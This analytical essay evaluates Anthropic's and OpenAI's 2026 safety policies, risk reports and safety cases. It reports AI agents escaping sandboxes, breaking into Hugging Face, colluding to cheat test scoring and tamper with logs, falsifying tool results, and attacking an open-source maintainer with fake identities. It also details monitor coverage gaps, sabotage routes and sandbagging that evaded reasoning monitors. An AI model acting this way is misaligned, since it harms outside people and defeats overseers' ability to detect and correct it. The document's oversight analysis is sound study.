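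Thomas didn't accept that the promise had made regulation less likely. Anthropic had hoped to show that precise thresholds worked, so that governments could require them. They turned out not to work very well, and he thought it better to discover this through a voluntary policy than through a law. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't answer Ó hÉigeartaigh's point that policymakers might have done more in 2023 if they had known how weak the promises were.

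Another critic wrote on LessWrong that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the conditions for pausing altogether. Karnofsky replied that other projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he had expected something similar here. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom, and who had made important decisions because of those promises.

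The critics have the stronger argument here. Evan Hubinger had told a sceptic that the 2023 policy's conditions for a pause were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had described where the lines were without promising that they would never move. He also said people should now trust such policies less, because the policies had depended on becoming regulation.

Others at Anthropic emphasised external circumstances. Sam Bowman wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" for policy and coordination. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that stopping wouldn't help anyone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the change was a U-turn. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment raises alarm.

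By dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic did lasting damage to the credibility of its future promises. Mowshowitz thinks the company should stop using the word "committed" and instead describe what it is "intending" to do. His advice applies equally to the promises that depend on competitors, since the board could remove those in the same way.

### Whether the trade was worth it

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the promise, explain why, and tell the public more.

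They also pointed out that Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing safeguard, and that no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed. The reports would cover some models that only Anthropic's staff could use, which matters because a model can be dangerous before its release.

They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to high risk but justifies the release wouldn't cause the public reaction that a pause would. They discounted this worry because they had never thought a pause likely. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports.

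Some of their criticism applies regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have put it at much of a disadvantage against competitors. It did neither, which suggests that competition doesn't fully explain why it made so few firm promises.

Williams and Freund also thought that a company that blames a lack of coordination should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive later campaigned more, calling in September for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limit how fast frontier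 AI advances.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months:

- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** clarified the threshold for automated research. It also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews of the risk reports.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
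- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** changed the research threshold again and narrowed the group of employees entitled to a completely unredacted risk report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

The weapons threshold now covers a model that could give a well-funded team what it would otherwise need a world-leading specialist for, one of perhaps a few hundred. Version 3.0 had required only that a model "significantly help" such a team. But Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse. The new wording gives testers a clearer idea of what to look for, but a model could greatly help a weapons programme without replacing its best scientist.

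The research threshold was harder to define. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The two can differ a lot, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce results twice as fast. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the rate of progress.

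By version 3.4, there were two ways to cross the threshold. The first was for AI to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second was for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at double the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible major cause. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each ordinarily improve threefold a year, for ninefold progress overall. Doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

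In July Anthropic also said that the threshold isn't crossed if progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI tools bring it back to normal, even though progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas this trend might continue at a steady rate. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

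Both rulings made the threshold harder to reach as Anthropic's models were approaching it. Each ruling has a sensible explanation, though the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic published its reasons, and four months later it declared the threshold met.

### Maturing and retreating at once

Version 3.0 of the policy describes risk in a more mature way than earlier versions, but it restricts Anthropic less than any of them did. The company has to explain its reasoning about all its public models and its riskiest internal ones, keep that explanation current, and account for changes in its safeguards. A safety case needs restrictions as well as explanations, because a company has little reason to make its argument convincing if it can release a model without a convincing one.

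On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic had determined that it met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic concluded that this model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model, while the determination is about the direction of the company's research.

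Karnofsky had predicted that people would find it easier to admit such things if the admission didn't trigger a pause. This episode fits his prediction but isn't strong proof of it, because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose serious risks. He says the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if Anthropic found that a model had crossed the equivalent threshold. Under version 3.4, that finding commits Anthropic to security research, closer monitoring and more scrutiny of its reports, but to a delay only if one of the conditions about competitors holds.

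Despite dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic later stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026). Amodei still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and described the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that he hoped to formalise over time. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself, but it is too early to know whether this pause qualifies.

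The decision is evidence that Anthropic would sometimes hold back a product even after dropping its pause commitment. But the company's leaders made that decision without any threshold in the policy requiring it. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current, and outsiders could not learn from it what conditions would end the pause.

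## Published risk reports measured against a full safety case

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025. No AI developer had previously published anything so close to a safety case for a real model.

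When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, it published a *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and, two weeks later, used nearly the same text in its first company-wide report under the new policy. That report, *Risk Report* (2026), covers sabotage by AI, automated research, and known and new chemical and biological weapons. The sabotage section takes up 45 of its roughly 100 pages and is the best part to compare with a safety case.

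### The argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Opus 4.6 did much of Anthropic's coding, for example, so it could have planted hidden weaknesses in the code or distorted the results of safety research. Anthropic focused on sabotage that might raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more.

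It looked mainly for "coherent" misalignment, a dangerous goal that the model pursues across many situations and tries to conceal. It treated "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances, separately. The argument has four claims:

- Anthropic's usual training is unlikely to give a model a dangerous coherent goal.
- Tests of Opus 4.6 found no such goal.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide one from those tests.
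- Opus 4.6 is too poor at secret reasoning and long-term planning to get an ambitious attack past the company's monitoring.

The claim about training rests mostly on experience. People had used earlier Claude models widely, including for important work, and Anthropic thought it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had been pursuing a dangerous goal. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor in training and ability. Anthropic also argued that its training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. To check this, staff gave Opus 4.5 its training code and asked it to score each task from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage such behaviour. No score was above 18, although the grader failed to run on a small minority of tasks. This is an odd kind of evidence, since one Claude model was judging the next one's training, but Anthropic presented it only as an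 attempt to put a number on its researchers' intuition.

In tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission, was aggressive about acquiring login credentials, and falsified the results of tools that had failed. In some tests where it operated a computer through the screen, it knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons development. Anthropic thought that eagerness to finish the assigned task explained most of the bad behaviour better than a secret goal would. It also admitted that a business simulation, which wasn't meant to test alignment, had revealed mildly worrying behaviour that its alignment tests hadn't led it to expect.

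These results would mean little if the model could recognise tests and behave well only during them. Anthropic called this the biggest challenge in this kind of assessment, but it had several reasons to think that Opus 4.6 couldn't do so consistently. The model still made careless mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident, even in work that Anthropic had trained it hard to do well. Its performance in mathematics didn't get worse when researchers paraphrased its written reasoning, so it probably wasn't hiding information in the exact wording.

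Anthropic also tested the skill directly. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model has to carry out a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its normal work, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 percent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. At that rate, the chance of five independent attempts all succeeding is about 1 in 5,000. But a real saboteur could wait for the easiest opportunities, and an attempt may fail because the model can't complete the task, not because the monitor catches it. Anthropic called the test weak evidence. Another test was supposed to show whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it, but Anthropic got such poor performance out of Opus 4.6 that it had no confidence in the results.

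Researchers had also tried the company's auditing methods on models deliberately made to misbehave. In one study, an automated auditor identified the problem in seven of ten models. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming at research, a form of sabotage that Anthropic worries about. The models in these studies were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only one study used models whose bad behaviour researchers had worked hard to hide.

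The claim about planning depended on an inability argument that was already weakening. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. The company had decided that a score below 0.6 on one set of tasks would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought anyone could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and to revise its plans when it learned something new. These staff know the job well, but Anthropic was relying on their judgement after the model had exceeded the company's own threshold.

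### Eight routes to a catastrophe

Anthropic described eight attack routes that it considered representative, without claiming that its safeguards would stop every conceivable attack. For each route, it rated how much protection came from the model's apparent lack of motive and how much came from monitoring or review.

| Route | What the model would have to do | Lack of motive | Monitoring or review |
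|---|---|---|---|
| Underperform at safety research | Simple acts, very often | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage selected safety research | Difficult acts, rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Plant weaknesses in code for later models to use | Difficult acts, rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poison the training data of later models | Moderately difficult acts, fairly often | Strong | Moderate |
| Copy itself to outside computers | Difficult acts, rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
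| Keep running unmonitored inside Anthropic | Difficult acts, fairly often | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage research at another AI company | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Manipulate decisions in a major government | Moderately difficult acts, very often | Strong | Weak |

An AI monitor checked at least a tenth of the prompts that most Anthropic employees gave to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. If a random tenth is checked, the chance of checking at least one of 20 acts of sabotage is about 88 percent. The chance is only 10 percent if there is a single act, and the monitor could still fail to detect it. Anthropic partly made up for this by requiring a person to review code before it went into shared systems. It had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers, and it hadn't tested its internal monitors from end to end.

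Monitoring helps least when a model can cause harm just by doing its job slightly badly. A model with the goal of slowing safety research could write slightly buggy code or suggest unpromising experiments without a complicated plan, so a monitor reading its reasoning might find nothing. Anthropic thought people still took part in enough of the research to limit the damage. At worst, it expected a particular experiment or safeguard to take about four times as long. Otherwise, it relied on its finding that the model had no such goal.

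That finding depends on the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide a goal, and the argument for that claim is nearly circular. The SHADE-Arena result is reassuring only if the model was trying its best. Anthropic conceded that deliberate failure was hard to rule out on tests of sabotage, but thought it unlikely for the reasons it had given about training. The main reason was that earlier models had shown no warning signs, which is reassuring only if those models weren't hiding them either. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might in principle behave well for many months to avoid being caught, but thought that less skilful models would have tried and failed first, and that somebody would have noticed.

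A later discovery makes "somebody would have noticed" harder to accept. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a test in January, the month before the sabotage report. Anthropic found out in August, after an earlier search for such incidents had missed the relevant records. The episode shows that a serious action by this model could go unnoticed for seven months even though the company had records of it. It isn't evidence of a hidden goal, because testers had told the model that it was in a simulation.

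### August 2026: a clearer argument and a worse rating

Anthropic's second company-wide report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. It focused on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, "Model 2", which Anthropic used internally and had no plans to release. Its argument about misalignment has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight without being noticed.

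Anthropic also stated how the claims fit together. For each kind of misalignment, the expected catastrophic harm is

*P* × *H* × *U*

where *P* is the chance that the misalignment exists, *H* is the harm it would cause if nothing stopped it, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic adds this up for misalignment it knows about, for undiscovered misalignment that affects many situations, and for undiscovered misalignment that affects only a few.

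| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists (*P*) | Harm if unchecked (*H*) | Fraction not prevented (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Undiscovered, in many situations | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat low |
| Undiscovered, in a few situations | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with chance | Low |

This improves on February because a reader who doubts one claim can see which part of the conclusion it affects. But "low" and "somewhat low" are too vague to multiply. The product of *P* and *U* is one in a hundred if each is one in ten, and one in a million if each is one in a thousand.

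The factors also depend on each other. If the models are better at evading oversight than Anthropic thinks, testers are more likely to have missed a dangerous goal and monitors are more likely to miss its effects, so *P* and *U* rise together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance that Anthropic is wrong about covert capabilities, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then at least one in 2,000, however small it would be otherwise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities did.

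Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true. He objects more strongly to two other claims. Anthropic argues that its safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread misalignment that it hasn't discovered, and he replies that a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it failed to notice. Anthropic also treats its eight routes as still representing the whole range of possible disasters. He argues that because Anthropic planned its defences with those routes in mind, success against them would show little about how it would handle something unexpected.

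Anthropic responded to the doubts by changing the rating. It judged that its claims supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation, in an assessment of Model 2, that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The models hadn't done badly on those tests, but the tests could no longer support as much confidence. Developers should adjust their safety arguments in this way when the evidence gets weaker.

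The August report also contained admissions that no company would put in a document meant only to defend a product. Anthropic had let contractors hold 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months while the biological weapons filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those filters date from May 2025, so the eleven months must have included February 2026, when Anthropic listed them among its protections against weapons. A company that relies on a safeguard in its safety argument also has to show where it has switched that safeguard off. Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming but thought better of Anthropic for making them, because it hadn't had to reveal so much.

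### Scope, objective, argument and upkeep

Anthropic defines the scope of these reports well, naming the models that matter most for each danger and explaining why the others pose less risk. In February it included models that outsiders can't normally use, such as a version for American government agencies with fewer refusals. That version helped with misuse more often than Anthropic had intended, though the company saw little sign that it was more likely to commit sabotage. Anthropic also acknowledged that it knew less about how customers used its models than about how its own staff did. The section on sabotage is about as specific as a safety engineer could ask, because it mostly covers one model's use within one company, whereas a single safety case for every Claude model would be hard to check.

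The scope had one gap, which was innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. Anthropic's February definition of sabotage included them, but the company's main claims were about goals, and a model without bad goals can still corrupt an important experiment by accident. In August Anthropic excluded honest mistakes from the definition, which made the argument consistent but did not reduce the danger.

The safety objective is vaguer. In February Anthropic said it had made the "strong argument" about sabotage that its policy recommends for the whole industry. It didn't say how strong the argument had to be, and it was judging its own work. It also concluded, in one sentence, that the company's work as a whole passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because of the low risks and the benefits of its position.

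These documents contain an argument, which is their biggest advance on what developers had published before. Readers can follow the steps, find the unsupported ones and quote Anthropic's own doubts when they challenge it. METR had access to the full text of the Opus 4.6 report and found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. The public version is harder to check because Anthropic removed some passages, including part of its evidence that the model was too unreliable to hide its goals, to protect commercial secrets.

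Anthropic also took upkeep seriously. In February it listed the circumstances that would cast doubt on its argument, among them:

- a new model that scores above 60 percent on SHADE-Arena, against 18 percent for Opus 4.6;
- a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward;
- a new model that does far more of its reasoning outside text that people can read;
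- a setting in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what a model is doing;
- an important area of safety or security research that runs with almost no expert review.

Several of these include a number, so Anthropic's staff can tell when a model has met them. When the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April, the company published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rather than extending the old argument to cover it. It corrected parts of the update three days later.

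The reports still go out of date quickly. Most of the evidence in the pilot dated from before 20 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), but Anthropic published the report more than two months later. By then it had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the pilot didn't cover. The August 2026 report appeared ten days after the British AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the records of those runs. It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October.

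None of this shows whether the argument affects what the company does. The pilot by Bowman and colleagues covered models already on sale, and customers were already using Opus 4.6 when Anthropic published its case for that model. In the August report, Anthropic describes a review before its own staff start using a new model, which is closer to when a safety case would normally be used.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

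Google DeepMind researchers had published a simpler argument about the same danger in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Phuong and colleagues argued that to scheme successfully, a model must be able to get around its overseers and must understand itself and its surroundings well enough to see what would help it. They wrote five tests for the first ability and eleven for the second. In their view, a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use. They ran the tests on leading models of the time and found no worrying level of either ability.

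This is a pure inability argument, which Phuong and colleagues explicitly offered as part of a safety case. It is easier to check than Anthropic's because nobody has to establish a model's motives. But by February 2026 Anthropic could no longer rely on inability alone for Opus 4.6, so it also needed evidence about the model's motives and about monitoring, which is much harder to get.

The paper is also research and doesn't record a product decision. Phuong and colleagues show what Google DeepMind's experts think a safety case could look like. Since the company can keep its actual safety cases private, outsiders can't learn what argument its reviewers accepted for a particular model, or how hard they questioned it.

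OpenAI puts its public evidence in system cards and doesn't promise to publish its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports. The system card for ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 product that could use a computer on its own, shows how much of its reasoning OpenAI publishes. OpenAI treated the product as High capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The card describes the threats OpenAI considered, its filters and monitors, and how testers attacked them.

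That covers one product and one main danger, misuse by customers, and connects the safeguards to the threats reasonably well. As a safety case it is less complete than Anthropic's reports, since a system card is organised around tests and the reader has to assemble much of the argument. But OpenAI writes a system card for a particular release and publishes it at the time, so it is closer to the release decision than a report that comes out every three to six months.

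### "Low" and "very low"

None of these documents gives a probability of catastrophe. The tests produce many numbers, such as the 18 percent on SHADE-Arena, but inferring the overall risk from them is a matter of judgement. Phuong and colleagues use a model's failure on a set of tests as the standard, OpenAI uses its capability thresholds and the adequacy of its safeguards, and Anthropic uses verbal ratings. Anthropic's policy page nevertheless says that its risk reports "quantify risk".

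Verbal ratings are hard to check. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected an editing mistake in the system card for Mythos 5. The summary had rated the alignment risk "low", but the correct rating, given in a later section, was "very low". Seven weeks after the correction, the difference between those two ratings was the main finding of the August report. Readers can't tell from the evidence alone which rating a model deserves, and they can't hold Anthropic to "very low" without knowing what range of probabilities the company means by it.

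## Summer 2026: two incidents and a training pause test the policies

In July 2026 AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations and people during cybersecurity tests. In August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It paused some of its training and released Astra in September.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

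OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but agents got out, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported in July.

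*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the exercises. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

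METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This differs from OpenAI's early explanation, and the difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed that aim.

Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent six days investigating at OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific (2026), which reprinted the opening of their report. They focused on the week that OpenAI had defined as the incident. The Decoder reported that METR had already called for companies to log such episodes and look for the root causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers doing the work.

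OpenAI had anticipated this kind of failure. The April 2025 version of its framework warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI would then struggle to track every other risk. At the High cyber level, the framework requires safeguards against misbehaving models before "large-scale internal deployment".

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its best models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. A safety case for its internal work would have had to claim that the test environments could contain the agents inside them, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence for that.

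### What the framework required at the Critical level

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

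The framework called for OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate standards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far.

OpenAI announced stricter security for Astra, including tighter isolation and encryption of the model's weights, and paused only the internal work that didn't yet comply. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and tests met the new requirements, while "a significant number" of other jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

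Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as specifying a standard. On a generous reading, the new controls were the standard, and OpenAI stopped whatever didn't meet them. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped everything until the standard was complete, and on 18 August it was still describing requirements it had "defined and started implementing" over the previous weeks. Neither August statement sets out a Critical standard with criteria for meeting it, so outsiders can't check the controls against one.

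On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach, "one that builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise the framework. It released Astra about two weeks later under the existing framework, and doesn't appear to have published a revised one by early December.

### The framework or the incident

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. That is true of part of what happened, but OpenAI took several separate measures for different reasons.

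The earliest followed directly from the break-in. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided individually which jobs could safely resume.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it gave both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, tied the two-week halt to the attack alone. Fortune (2026) also attributed the halt to the attack, and it attributed further security restrictions to Astra's test results.

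OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run paused for longer. As of 18 August, it wanted to do smaller runs first to check its safeguards and collect more evidence that the models would behave. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It didn't report the results of the smaller runs or how much evidence it had considered enough.

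The incident caused the broadest pause, while most of the extra restrictions on Astra came from the framework. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to stop training when an agent escapes. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it promises only to check the information and review whether they are sufficient. Its response to the break-in therefore went beyond what its policy required, but its response to the Critical finding arguably fell short.

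The pause is still good evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop valuable work for safety reasons without a regulator ordering it to. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This specific rule for stopping work is more useful in an emergency than a threshold that staff assess before a release.

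But the attack came from agents that OpenAI was running before it suspected any model of reaching Critical, its top capability threshold. The thresholds were based on what a model could do, but the break-in also depended on how many agents were running, what they could access and who was monitoring them. Although more capable models would have made the attack worse, a model didn't need to reach Critical to attack another company.

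### Mythos 5 in the British test

On 28 July the AI Security Institute discovered that agents had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. It had run the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

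Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. Dunton (2026) notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that neither model was commercially available in the configuration the institute tested.

In October the institute published a fuller account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which reported that no harm had resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much they had improved.

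In its October assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and noted that the test had run with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards.

Because of these conditions, the incident is limited evidence about the product that customers use. Anthropic had found four other cases of Claude reaching real systems during tests, all in evaluations built by the same partner. It explained that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it. That explanation is reassuring because a model that believes nothing is real might behave better once it learns the truth. The institute's replay weakens it, because telling the model that the target was real did not change its behavior, though the model may not have believed it.

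### The argument for releasing Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI based the rating partly on tests in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

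The evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, saw Astra find serious, previously unknown flaws in real products but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating.

OpenAI had conceded that Astra was capable of such attacks, so it couldn't use an inability argument. It had to argue from control and trustworthiness instead, as Clymer and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that developers would. OpenAI considered two ways Astra might cause severe harm: a criminal could misuse it, or it could attack something on its own initiative.

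To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added filters, and reserved its most advanced cyber skills for vetted defenders. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack with ordinary access and 92 percent with the access meant for defenders. Four private companies tried to break the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and it added protections against them.

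Against attacks by the model itself, OpenAI relied mainly on evidence that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor. It also monitored Astra's reasoning and actions in most products, as it did internally. The same system card shows why the monitoring is less reassuring than it sounds:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target when the assigned cyber task was too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
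| Tried to get round a monitor that had refused a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past other barriers, such as denied access | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Followed instructions about the form of its own written reasoning, at medium length | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of maths problem it could solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

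Astra is safer on the first four measures but harder to supervise on the last two, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful when the model can control what it writes or work without writing anything. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately fail tests of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the cases. The company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this without being told to. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better on most sabotage tasks, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text.

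OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the release, acknowledges the loss of visibility but responds that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. This response is partly circular, because the evidence of good behaviour comes from tests that Astra may recognise. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and found that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence either way.

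OpenAI had a reasonable reply for one of its tests. When it removed the simulated coding tasks in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. But this can't remove tasks in which Astra noticed the evaluation and didn't mention it, which is more of a worry with a model that writes down less.

Rare misbehaviour also adds up over many tasks, since 34 flags in 54,218 tasks is about 630 per million. The flags cover actions such as deleting a user's cloud data without permission or switching off monitoring, and most would fall far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI cautions that the simulation used its own employees' tasks and doesn't directly measure how safe the model is for customers.

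The most troubling result came from the British institute, which had built a new test from recent cases of models attacking open-source projects and simulated every website and person in it. Astra went outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Its methods included malicious code and fake identities, much like those in the July incident. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute couldn't yet tell how far this explained the attacks.

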